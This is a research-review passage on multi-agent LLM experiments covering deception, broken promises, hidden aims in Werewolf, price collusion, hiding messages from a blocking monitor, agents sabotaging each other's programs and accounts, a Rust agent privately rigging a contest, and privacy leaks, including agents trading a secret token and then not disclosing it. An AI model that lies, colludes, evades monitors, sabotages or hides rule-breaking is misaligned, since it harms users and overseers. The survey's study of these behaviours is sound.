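Huang and colleagues tested this with two simulated drones exploring a grid. Each cell is worth 2, 1, 0 or −1 points, and −1 marks a hazard. In every round, a coordinator picks four cells and sends them to the first drone, which can see the whole map. The first drone passes the cells and their values to the second drone, which cannot see the map. The second drone chooses a cell, and then the first drone chooses from the rest. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score and, subject to that, their own.

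The first drone misreported 72 of 128 values (56%). It did so in all eight runs, at rates from 37.5% to 75%. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

The reason lies in the instructions. Suppose the two best cells are worth 2 and 1. If the first drone reports them truthfully, the second drone takes the 2 and leaves the 1. If the first drone makes the lesser cell look better, it gets the 2 instead. The team scores 3 either way. In the run that Huang's team describes round by round, the deception worked all four times. The first drone finished with 8 points and its partner with 4, which together was the highest score the team could have earned.

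The lies therefore did not hurt the team in that run, and the drone arguably did exactly what its instructions rewarded. But in the last round it also reported a hazard as worth 1 point, though its partner happened to choose another cell. A map with false entries is dangerous to anyone who relies on it later, even if the first lie was harmless.

Huang and colleagues attribute the false reports to the combination of a second, selfish goal and a partner that could not check the reports. They did not run a version without the selfish goal or one in which the partner could check, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. They also counted every wrong value as a false report, which would include copying errors.

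### Broken promises

The first drone's private information was a map, but an agent's intentions are also private until it acts, and it can misreport those too. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do what they announce. In each round, five agents each wrote a private plan, announced their intended actions one after another, and then chose their real actions. After seeing the results, they rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Each game lasted ten rounds. The researchers used six games and three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick), and ran each of 126 combinations 20 times.

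In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 worth of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead, compared with $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, because the others share the extra cost. So each diner wants the others to order cheaply and has a reason to promise to do the same.

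GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in this game, but only 15.3% in a game where everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every promise in that second game and broke 61.9% in one where somebody has to volunteer to give up some reward. Llama 4 Maverick broke between 10.2% and 98.6% of its promises, depending on the game. A model's honesty in one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to its honesty in another.

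Some broken promises helped the group. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises to fellow diners by saying they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned $2.99 each, nearly the most they could all have earned. GPT-5.2 agents broke promises about as often but earned $2.00.

Honesty also improved in some groups without any improvement in cooperation. When GPT-5.2 and Claude dined together, at first they promised to order cheaply but ordered the expensive dish about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive dish. Their ratings of each other rose from about 1.3 to 4, but everyone still earned $2.00, so an operator who tracked only trust between the agents would have missed that the diners were no better off.

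Mixing models hurt the one that acted on the others' announcements. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62. These averages are roughly what would result if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and the Llama agent ordered the cheap one half the time. Each time it ordered the cheap dish, it lost $1.80 and each Claude agent gained $3.20. The Llama agent did slightly worse when it announced last, after seeing the other announcements, presumably because it had more false promises to act on. The gap did not close over ten rounds. It was much smaller in the other games, where acting on a false promise transfers money less directly to the agent that broke it.

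When agents broke promises, they had usually written in their private plans that they would. In the games with the most broken promises, this was true more than 90% of the time. But the prompt may have encouraged this behaviour, because it came close to suggesting a lie. It included an instruction for agents to maximise their own outcome, separate questions about what they planned to do and what they would say, and a reminder that the final choice was private.

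*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by much of the same team, removed the planning stage and found much less sign of intent. It told each of nine models what it and the other players had supposedly announced, then asked for its real action in a single round. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. They took about 73% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, but 38% of the opportunities to gain at its expense. Most models seldom acknowledged, in the reasons they gave, that they were breaking a promise.

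The two results are compatible. A model that has to write a plan and an announcement separately leaves a record of any difference between them, whereas a model asked for an action and a brief reason can simply work out which action benefits it most. In the second study, the model also hadn't made the promise itself. The second result is more worrying for monitoring, because a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for talk of deception would miss most of these cases.

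### One player with a different aim

In the promise games, every agent knew that the others were self-interested. A team can also contain a member whose aim has changed without the others knowing. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Even More Deception*, using the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who remove one player each night. The other six are villagers, who try to identify the werewolves and vote them out by day. Each night, one villager, the seer, secretly learns one player's role, and another, the doctor, can protect one player.

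The researchers changed one player's aim to either its own survival alone or a win for the opposing team, and left the rest of the game unchanged. They ran 30 games for each combination of role, aim and model, using four models.

When no player's aims were changed, the village won about 71% of games. Making a villager, seer or doctor care only about surviving lowered that by 14 percentage points on average, although the drop could have been due to chance for most combinations of model and role. Selfish doctors did the most damage. On Qwen 3.5, for example, they protected themselves 38% of the time, up from 6%. The selfish players did not survive significantly more often.

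A seer who wanted the werewolves to win did the most harm, lowering the village's win rate by as much as 57 points. These seers often reported a few true findings first, then used the trust they had earned to accuse innocent players. The seer has the most private information in the game, and nobody else can check it.

The researchers periodically asked the other players whether someone might be pursuing a different aim, but the players mostly failed to identify who it was. The researchers also used software to measure how similar the players' texts were. The private reasoning fell into distinct groups according to the player's aim, but the public statements overlapped heavily.

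That overlap is weaker evidence of concealment than it may appear. "Ada is a werewolf" and "Ada is a villager" are very similar by most measures, but they make conflicting claims, and one of them may decide the game. Fauchard and colleagues did not analyse what the statements claimed, so the statements may have contained clues that the comparison missed. The players' failure to name the culprit is the stronger finding.

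Agents lied less boldly in another party game, Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate their crewmates. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with agents based on Llama 3.2, an older and weaker model. The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and seldom told outright lies, and deception rarely helped them win. The first drone in Huang's experiment could not be vague because it had to send a number for every cell.

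### Messages that steady play

Letting agents talk can make their behavior more stable, even though they often break their word. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of agents played one of four simple games for ten rounds, in some cases exchanging one sentence of cheap talk (non-binding communication) before each round. Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without these messages, but only 18.9% of the time with them.

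The agents also both chose the cooperative action more often, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, and each earned 0.4 to 1.0 more per round on a scale from 0 to 5.

Much of this improvement came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and IBM's Granite, that tended to switch actions at every opportunity when they had no messages. Qwen agents did so in 91.5% of their runs without messages. They switched this way even in a game where one of the two actions is always better. Messages lowered the switching rate by 83 points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 and 8 points for the other two models. In 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages made play less steady. All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may not have this habit.

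The content of the messages explains only part of the effect. When the researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message, a real message from the partner reduced Qwen's expected switching by 13 points, while irrelevant text reduced it by 7.

These results are consistent with the findings on broken promises, because Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their actions, not whether they did what they had announced. GPT-5.2 was extremely predictable in the restaurant game even though it almost never ordered what it had said it would. An operator who wants predictable agents may therefore benefit from letting them talk, but an agent's partners should still rely more on its past actions than on what it says it will do.

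### Catching a liar

An agent that relies on others for information has to notice when one of them is unreliable. Anthropic tested this with a listener that cannot see the world it is in and has to make 10 to 15 decisions about it, such as which of two routes to take. Four scouts send it reports, and each scout covers a part of the world that overlaps with the others' parts. The scouts follow a script, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

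The listener can detect the liar because the scouts' reports overlap. If one scout says the coast road is clear and another says it is blocked, the listener knows that one of them is wrong but not which. Once a third scout also says it is blocked, the first becomes suspect, and the listener can discount its other reports too. Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that discounts suspect scouts in this way and with another that averages all the reports.

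Most listeners became less accurate as the bad scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 stayed at around 85%, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios. Anthropic observes that all its models understand in the abstract that a source may have its own interests, but the weaker ones did not act on this unless prompted to.

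Comparing the scouts' reports won't expose a scout that lies only about places no other scout can see. Comparison would also fail if two of the scouts told the same lie. In those cases the listener needs some way to check the facts directly.

### Paying for checks

Checking usually takes resources, so an agent also has to decide what to check. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this choice with a game called MixTalk. A sender knows 12 or 24 facts about, say, a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim. It writes a message to make the case look good, and may leave facts out. Up to half of the facts are checkable, but each check costs money and the receiver can afford only a few. The receiver then estimates all the facts, including those the sender left out. A sender caught lying about a checkable fact gets a heavy penalty.

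Five models played both roles against one another, with 90 games per pairing. The table gives the average results for games with 12 facts. The last column is roughly the receiver's accuracy minus what it spent on checks.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Spent on checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
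| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Kimi and Gemini fit that pattern, but GPT-4.1 mini was below average in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a rule. The table also suggests a different reading. All five receivers were about equally accurate, so the weaker ones were no more gullible, and nearly all the difference in their payoffs came from how much they spent on checks.

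This kind of weakness is fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave Grok a short summary of which claims the best receivers had checked and how much they had spent. In the version with 24 facts, Grok's checking costs fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6%, with no loss of accuracy.

The team also measured paranoia, its term for rejecting true claims. GPT-5 mini did this most, for 22% of the facts when weighted by importance, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yet GPT-5 mini had the best payoff of any receiver, partly because it checked so little. Wrongly rejecting a claim only reduced accuracy somewhat in this game, but in an insurance office it could deny an honest patient treatment.

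The researchers also changed the rules for one pair of models. When the receiver could check nothing and claims were free, the sender invented and exaggerated much more. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the lies nearly disappeared, but the sender left out whatever was unfavorable. The receiver was most accurate under the second set of rules and least accurate under the first. These results broadly match what theory predicts about claims that can and can't be checked, except that the sender's silence revealed less than it does in Milgrom's argument.

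### Why more distrust is not the answer

Telling agents to be more suspicious can protect them from lies but also lead them to dismiss true information. In the hidden-profile tests described earlier, groups failed because they went along with the majority when a single member had the decisive fact. A rule of ignoring whoever is alone would stop the lying scout but also silence that member, while a rule of always listening to whoever is alone would let both through. Anthropic likewise says that simply making agents more trusting or more sceptical improves one result and worsens the other. Fauchard and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety instructions limited the damage from a hostile agent but weakened collaboration among the rest.

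The lying scout contradicts other scouts about the same road, whereas the lone member of a hidden-profile group adds a fact that the others lack. An agent could therefore be suspicious of claims that contradict other reports while staying open to new facts. This approach fails when a liar invents a fact that nobody else can dispute, as the treacherous seer did.

Checking an agent's reports can help a group more than changing how much it trusts the agent. Suppose that ten times a year, an agent reports something that would reverse the group's decision. Eight of the reports are true, and acting on them saves $100 each. The other two are lies, and acting on them costs $300 each. A group that always believes the agent gains $200 over the year, and one that never does gains nothing. A group that pays $20 to have each report reliably checked gains $600.

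The conflict between trust and scepticism limits what an instruction can achieve with a given model, but a better model can improve at both. Mythos 5 did well on Anthropic's test with the lying scout and was also far ahead of the other models on the company's hidden-profile test.

### Agreeing on prices

In the experiments so far, some agents misled others in the same system. Agents can also cooperate with each other using information that people outside the system lack. In price-fixing, the standard example, customers see the prices but not the messages in which the sellers agreed on them.

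Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, called Bertrand competition, the cheapest seller gets the customers. If the sellers meet only once, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price is barely above cost.

When sellers compete repeatedly, even agents that aren't malicious can work out that keeping prices high may pay better than undercutting. Suppose three sellers each have a cost of 10 and charge 15. They share the sales, so each earns about 1.67 a round. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny earns nearly 5, but only once if the others respond by cutting their prices to cost. With n sellers, holding the price pays better if the game is likely to last more than n rounds.

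When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they colluded. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Anthropic calls this collusion as well, but matching prices are ambiguous evidence, because sellers with the same cost also end up charging the same price when they compete as hard as they can. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far prices stayed above cost, and Anthropic's account does not give the prices.

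Copies of one model may still collude without exchanging messages, because they tend to act alike. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name. Sellers that think alike can keep prices high without an agreement, because each can predict that the others will do what it does.

Huang and colleagues saw collusion much less regularly. Their three sellers had a cost of 10 and played ten rounds, and each could send a message to the others along with its price. No prompt mentioned coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more.

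| Additional instructions | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 5 |
| Value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Value long-term returns, with a patient personality | 3 of 5 |

With five runs of each, these differences could easily be chance. The measure is also imprecise, because prices can rise without the sellers colluding. The experiment does show that agents able to talk to each other don't always collude. It also shows that the same prompt can produce a price war in one run and high prices in the next, so an operator can infer little about the next run from a single test with fierce competition.

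If sellers collude through messages, an operator who can read those messages may catch them, unless the sellers learn to hide what they mean. Huang's team tested a simple version of this. One agent had to convey the number 35,000 to another while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain a number. The sender never succeeded in ten runs of ten rounds each. Its hints were either clear enough for the third agent to block or too obscure for the recipient to understand. But the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and had no code agreed in advance, so the result is weak evidence that current models would also fail. The part on field trials and incidents describes unauthorised coordination outside the laboratory.

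### Three agents and one program

In the experiment described at the start of this report, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The agents did not know about each other and did not set out to deceive anyone. Each had its own virtual machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

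With every model, the agents soon took the others' interference for sabotage and responded in kind. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own software as something harmless or as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stop, or agreed on a way to settle the matter.
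- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended by force or never ended.

The 98% figure reflects how the runs ended more than what happened during them. In some runs, a Mythos 5 agent first locked the other agents out and only later reversed this and negotiated. On a real company's server, the conflict could have done serious damage in the hours before the truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action sooner.

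A truce also isn't always good for the people who gave the instructions. In the best cases, the agents apologized, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent working in Rust proposed criteria that looked neutral but that it expected to favor Rust, and noted privately that it should not appear to be choosing a metric to suit itself. Two of the three agents lost and conceded gracefully, which meant they abandoned their instructions because of a contest that no human had approved.

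### Ignorance or incompatible aims

Some dispute was unavoidable because the three instructions could not all be carried out on one shared program, but it did not have to lead to sabotage. An engineer who found a colleague rewriting the same program in another language would probably ask who had requested it.

The agents' ignorance of one another's orders seems to account for much of the escalation. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents had worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. Their own orders stayed the same, but they responded differently once they had a different explanation for the interference.

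Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the agents began equally uninformed whichever model they ran on, yet outcomes ranged from a truce almost every time with some models to mostly force or stalemate with others. Anthropic attributes the older models' worst behaviour to a repeated failure to consider what the other agents might be trying to do. The Rust agent's contest also suggests that learning the truth does not remove a conflict of aims, since that agent knew exactly what the others wanted and still looked for a way to win, although by much more civil means.

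Measuring the two causes separately would require at least two more versions of the experiment. In one, the agents would have the same incompatible instructions but know about each other from the start. In the other, they would not know about each other but would have compatible instructions, such as working on different parts of the program. Anthropic reports only the version with both problems. If telling the agents about each other removed most of the sabotage, adding a sentence to each prompt would be a simple remedy. A similar sentence in the hidden-profile experiments helped but did not solve the problem.

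### Scripted liars and exact payoffs

Anthropic's bad scout lies at a fixed rate whatever the listener does, so contradictions accumulate and the listener gradually learns whom to ignore. A real deceiver could tell the truth until people trusted it, as the treacherous seers in Werewolf did. If it then lied only once, when it mattered most, the listener would have no earlier lies to learn from. The senders in MixTalk choose their lies, but each game consists of one message, so they can't build or lose a reputation.

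The payoffs are also unusually clear. In the promise and pricing games, the prompt states what each outcome is worth and tells the agent to maximise its payoff. In Werewolf and Among Us, lying is part of the rules. An agent booking a hotel or reviewing an invoice rarely has such an explicit reward for misleading someone, and its developers have usually trained it to be honest, so it may lie less often than these experiments suggest. But a sales agent with a target to meet has a similar incentive to mislead, and the people it misled would be real customers.

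The models may also have recognised the games. The prisoner's dilemma and the divided restaurant bill appear in many textbooks, so a model that betrays its partners in them could be repeating the textbook answer. It may behave differently in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives. Shi and colleagues warn against using the rates from their repeated games to estimate how often deployed systems deceive.

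## Tests of whether agents keep their users' information private

An agent that never lies can still harm its user by revealing too much. Forcing agents to disclose what they know is the best remedy on hidden-profile tasks, but it is not an option when the facts are private. Privacy benchmarks for multi-agent systems therefore give agents a task that requires some disclosure and count what they reveal beyond what the task requires.

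### What arranging a meeting gives away

Suppose two assistants are looking for an hour when their users, Maya and Omar, are both free. Omar's assistant proposes Tuesday at ten, and Maya's replies, "Not Tuesday, she has a hospital appointment." Maya's assistant only needed to say "Not Tuesday," but it also gave Omar information about her health that he didn't need.

Leaving out the reason has no downside, but the refusals themselves reveal information. Suppose Omar's assistant estimates a 10% chance that Maya has a standing commitment on Tuesday mornings, and assumes that without one she would be busy on half of them. After one refusal, the estimate rises to 18%, after four weekly refusals to 64%, and after six to 88%. If Omar knows that a clinic near Maya's office sees patients on Tuesday mornings, he may guess that she has appointments there.

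Maya's assistant could reveal less about her calendar, but finding a meeting time would then take longer. If she has six free slots and only one of them suits Omar, her assistant can list all six in one message or offer them one at a time in random order, which takes 3.5 offers on average and reveals one free slot per offer. It has to reveal at least one free slot to schedule a meeting.

Private information can leak by three routes:

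- An agent states it outright to someone who shouldn't have it, as with the hospital appointment.
- It passes through messages between agents or through shared memory, which the user never sees.
- Someone infers it from behaviour, such as which times an agent refuses or how quickly it raises its offers.

A filter that searches outgoing text for diagnoses and account numbers can catch some leaks of the first kind. It catches the second kind only if the operator also runs it inside the system. It cannot catch the third kind, because the text it searches contains nothing private.

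### Negotiating with something to hide

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) presents 200 negotiations, each among three to seven agents. Each agent has some facts it may share and others that would hurt its user if revealed. The private facts matter to the outcome, so agents can't ignore them. The agents can message one another individually or as a group, and they succeed only if all of them accept the same proposal within ten rounds.

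In one task, four agents negotiate an agreement to add at least 400 megawatts of renewable energy to a grid. Ben, a commissioner, knows that a data centre covered by a non-disclosure agreement will soon raise demand by 15%, so he needs at least 600 megawatts, and quickly. Whenever he argues for more power or more speed, the others have reason to ask why. In the run the paper shows, Ben's agent told another agent in a private message that a very large project was coming.

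After each negotiation, GPT-5 rated whether the transcript revealed each private fact fully, partly or not at all. The table gives the percentage of private facts that leaked. In one version of the test, the agents had to work out which facts were sensitive. In the other, their instructions listed those facts and the penalties for disclosing them.

| Model | Not told what was private: any leak | of which full | Told what was private: any leak | of which full |
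|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 10.5% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 11.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 11.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 12.6% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The explicit instructions halved GPT-5's full leaks but hardly changed those of Claude Opus 4.1. The models differed much more in how often they hinted at a private fact than in how often they fully disclosed one. When they weren't told what was private, every model fully leaked between 10% and 13% of its private facts, while partial leaks ranged from 25% to 49%.

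The method probably overstates the partial leaks. The judge had the whole transcript, including private messages that some agents never received, so it could combine hints that no single agent could have. It also answered questions that named the secret, which is easier to confirm than to guess. For example, it had to say whether one could infer that a chairman had a personal financial interest in a project.

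Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how much leaks cost the user, which a count of leaks doesn't show. The test covers one kind of secret, the user's limit in a negotiation. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, has 1,764 scenarios about refunds, medical bills, second-hand sales and similar matters. The counterparty follows a fixed program. If the agent discloses its user's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that limit and does not change its offer.

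A careful rule-based agent that never disclosed anything achieved 70% of the best result available to an honest agent. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the agent achieved 0%. For the earlier buyer who would pay up to $1,000, if the best price bargaining could achieve were $750, the careful agent would pay about $825 without the extra sentence and $1,000 with it.

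The 17 open-weight models in Liu's test disclosed the user's price limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. Naming a price counted as disclosure only if the sentence presented it as a limit. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% breached at least one duty to the user, such as keeping a secret or asking before accepting a poor offer. Liu tested remedies on one model, and neither better prompts nor a check in the surrounding software helped much.

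The loss from disclosure is a worst case. Liu notes that today's LLM counterparties often fail to exploit a user's limit even when they know it, and the experiments on bargaining over several attributes showed the same for other private preferences. But users can't know in advance whether their agent's counterparty will exploit what it learns.

### Calendars

The meeting between Maya and Omar is a small version of the task in *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Five agents each manage a private calendar with 16 slots, and they have to schedule five meetings one after another, each involving three of the agents. A meeting succeeds only if every participant writes it into the same slot. The calendars are crowded, so agents often have to move an errand or an earlier meeting, and some of these are more disruptive to move than others.

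Every errand has a private description, and some descriptions are very sensitive. Agents never need each other's descriptions to find a slot, but they do need to share some information about their availability and how inconvenient rescheduling would be. Zou's team therefore measures leakage of these two kinds of information separately.

For availability, the researchers measure how much the other agents learn. They assume that an observer starts out thinking each slot in someone's calendar is equally likely to be free or busy. The score for one observer and one calendar in one round is

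leakage = the sum over all slots of |belief after the round − 0.5|

If Omar's assistant becomes 90% sure that Maya is busy on Tuesday at ten, and she is, that slot adds 0.4 to the leakage score. If it becomes equally sure but is wrong, the slot adds nothing, because Zou and colleagues count only movements towards the truth. After each round, they ask the agents what they believe, using a prompt that isn't part of the game. A separate model that read the messages found more leakage than the agents reported, so the researchers treat the scores as a lower bound.

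The table gives the results for the games in which some errands cost more to move than others.

| Model | Meetings scheduled | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 3.5 |

Models that leaked more information generally scheduled more meetings, as one would expect if coordination requires disclosure. But DeepSeek's agents leaked more than four times as much as Llama's, and the share of meetings they scheduled was only about 7 percentage points higher. In the games where moving anything carried the same penalty, Qwen scheduled 93.3% of its meetings with a leakage score of 10.5, while DeepSeek scheduled 89.6% with a score of 19.2. Much of what DeepSeek revealed was therefore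 probably unnecessary. The comparison is rough, because different models shared each game and an agent's success depended partly on its partners.

If an agent doesn't mention how inconvenient a slot is for its user, the other agents can't divide the inconvenience fairly, a problem the completion rate doesn't measure. GPT-5.4 Mini, which leaked little, had the highest avoidable costs in these games and the most uneven division of them. Llama 4 Maverick leaked even less and had the lowest avoidable costs, although that measure excludes meetings that an agent failed to schedule.

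Zou and colleagues also include three older scheduling programs that exchange fixed types of message instead of conversing freely. One sends the full cost of every slot to whoever called the meeting, which produces good schedules but protects privacy poorly. Another sends only whether a proposed slot is possible. The third lets the operator choose a level of disclosure between these two. None of the programs can mention a detail such as a hospital, because their messages have no field for it.

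### Messages the user never sees

The first two benchmarks concern agents that work for different people. Agents inside one company's system also pass information to each other all the time, and an auditor who reads only the final answer won't see these messages. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) gives an example from a healthcare system, where a scheduling agent returned a harmless appointment confirmation to the user but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent that only had to verify something.

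One benchmark has 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In each scenario, a coordinating agent assigns parts of a job to worker agents. The scenario includes a set of sensitive fields and specifies which of them the job requires. Any other sensitive field that turns up counts as a leak. The researchers collected 4,979 runs with five models and checked three places for leaks.

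| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, one agent doing the whole job | 43.2% |
| Final output, several agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, several agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Any of the three places, several agents | 68.9% |

Dividing the job among agents made the final output safer, presumably because the agent that wrote it had seen less of the record or only a summary. But the agents also had to send each other messages, and these leaked private information in more than two-thirds of runs. Nearly every run with a leak had one in the messages. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have found leaks in 27.2% of runs and missed another 41.7%. The missed runs made up about 60% of all runs with leaks.

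How much an internal leak matters depends on who can read the messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues count a diagnosis that reaches a scheduling agent as a leak, even if both agents run on the same hospital's server and nobody outside sees it. They defend this strict rule because systems log and store internal messages, where an intruder or an infrastructure provider may find them, and because European and North American privacy laws require organisations to limit internal sharing too. These are good reasons to reduce internal leaks, but the 68.8% internal rate is still not comparable with the rate at which secrets reach outsiders.

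The five models are also old. The newest date from 2024, and a current model might include less unnecessary information in its instructions to workers. But a coordinator would still have an incentive to send the whole record, because doing so avoids follow-up questions and ordinary tests of task completion don't penalize it.

### Pressure from other agents

In the tests so far, nobody tried very hard to extract a secret. Agents that spend time among other agents may have incentives to reveal private information and may see other agents reveal it.

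In *Got a Secret?* (2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa simulated a month on a social network whose members were all LLM agents. The network had 124 communities and 2,533 agents with sensitive attributes in ten areas of life. Leakage was 19.95% on an existing test in which a model is questioned once, in isolation, and 45.3% on the network. It was still 37.8% when a prompt told agents to redact private details. Only about 2,500 of 111,000 items on the network leaked anything, so these percentages can't refer to individual posts.

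*Got a Secret?* reports that replies to messages that leaked private information also leaked some 12.8% of the time, eight times the usual rate, and describes this as contagion. Imitation is a plausible explanation, but so is subject matter, since a thread about depression invites disclosures from everyone who joins it. Leak rates ranged from 2% to 16% across communities, and the community was as good a predictor of leaks as the model was.

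In November 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio reported an experiment in which other agents asked for a secret in exchange for their help. Nine coding agents had to repair a broken pricing service and had instructions to keep an access token confidential. They could find the solution on a forum with 24 other agents, but an agent first had to hand over the token and run an installation script.

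24 Канал's *Исследование показало, как ИИ-агенты раскрывают секреты под давлением других ботов* (2026) reports that agents gave up the token in 2% of trials on an ordinary help board and in 15% of 181 trials where the other agents set conditions. They never ran the unknown script on the ordinary board, but ran it in 24% of the trials with conditions. The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another model would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the rest.

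Leakage varied widely between models. GPT-6.1 Sol refused to reveal the token in all 50 of its trials, while two cheaper models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of the leakage. Zero leaks in 50 trials is still compatible with a true leak rate of several per cent.

Most of the agents that broke the rule did not mention it afterwards. Of 43 agents that traded the token for access, eight told the user without being asked, and the others admitted it when asked directly. The pattern was the same for the script, where agents disclosed 15 of 117 cases unprompted and 109 after a direct question. These counts are too large to come from the 181 trials alone, so they presumably include further runs. An operator can ask an agent in one sentence, at the end of a job, whether it shared any credentials.

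The results are preliminary because they come from an internal hackathon, and the averages depend on which nine agents took part. The conditional offer also combined two requests, so an agent could not get the solution by accepting only one. Still, the setup is realistic in one respect. The agents had a clear instruction and a legitimate goal, and they could see no way to reach the goal without breaking the instruction.

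### Hiding a limit in the offers

An agent can obey every instruction about what not to say and still reveal its user's limit through its offers. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, so its second increase ($100) is 40% of its first ($250). If each later increase is also 40% of the one before, the remaining increases add up to about $67, and an insurer that does this calculation will estimate the budget at $3,017. Encrypting the budget wouldn't prevent this, because the insurer needs only the offers to make the estimate.

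Rani's remedy is to add random amounts to the offers, using a guarantee called differential privacy. Computer scientists developed it so that organisations could publish figures from a database without revealing whether any particular person was in it. Applied to bargaining, it requires that two nearby budgets produce almost the same offers. For any set of possible offer sequences S, and any two budgets that differ by no more than a chosen amount,

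P(offers in S, given one budget) ≤ e^ε × P(offers in S, given the other budget) + δ

The number ε limits how much the offers can reveal, and smaller values give more privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 0.5, so that e^ε is about 1.65, and ignore δ. If the insurer initially considers budgets of $3,000 and $3,050 equally likely, and the guarantee covers budgets that far apart, no sequence of offers can make it more than about 62% sure of either. This limit holds however the insurer analyzes the offers and whatever else it knows about the other negotiations.

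The protection weakens for budgets that are further apart. For budgets ten such steps apart, the factor of 1.65 compounds to about 148. The insurer could then be 99% sure that Alice's budget is $3,000 and not $3,500 without any violation of the guarantee. An operator therefore has to consider the whole range of plausible budgets when choosing ε.

In Rani's method, the agent first uses a formula to calculate an offer that rises steadily towards the budget. It then adds a random amount, which is large in the early rounds and falls to zero by the last. If the result exceeds the budget, the agent offers the budget instead.

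To test this, Rani generated 3,000 synthetic negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of machine-learning model to infer the budget from the offers. An estimate within about $300 counted as correct. Without the random amounts, the models were correct 82% to 83% of the time. With them, accuracy fell by 43 to 50 percentage points, to between 33% and 40%. Guessing the middle of the range would be correct about 10% of the time, so the offers still revealed some information about the budget.

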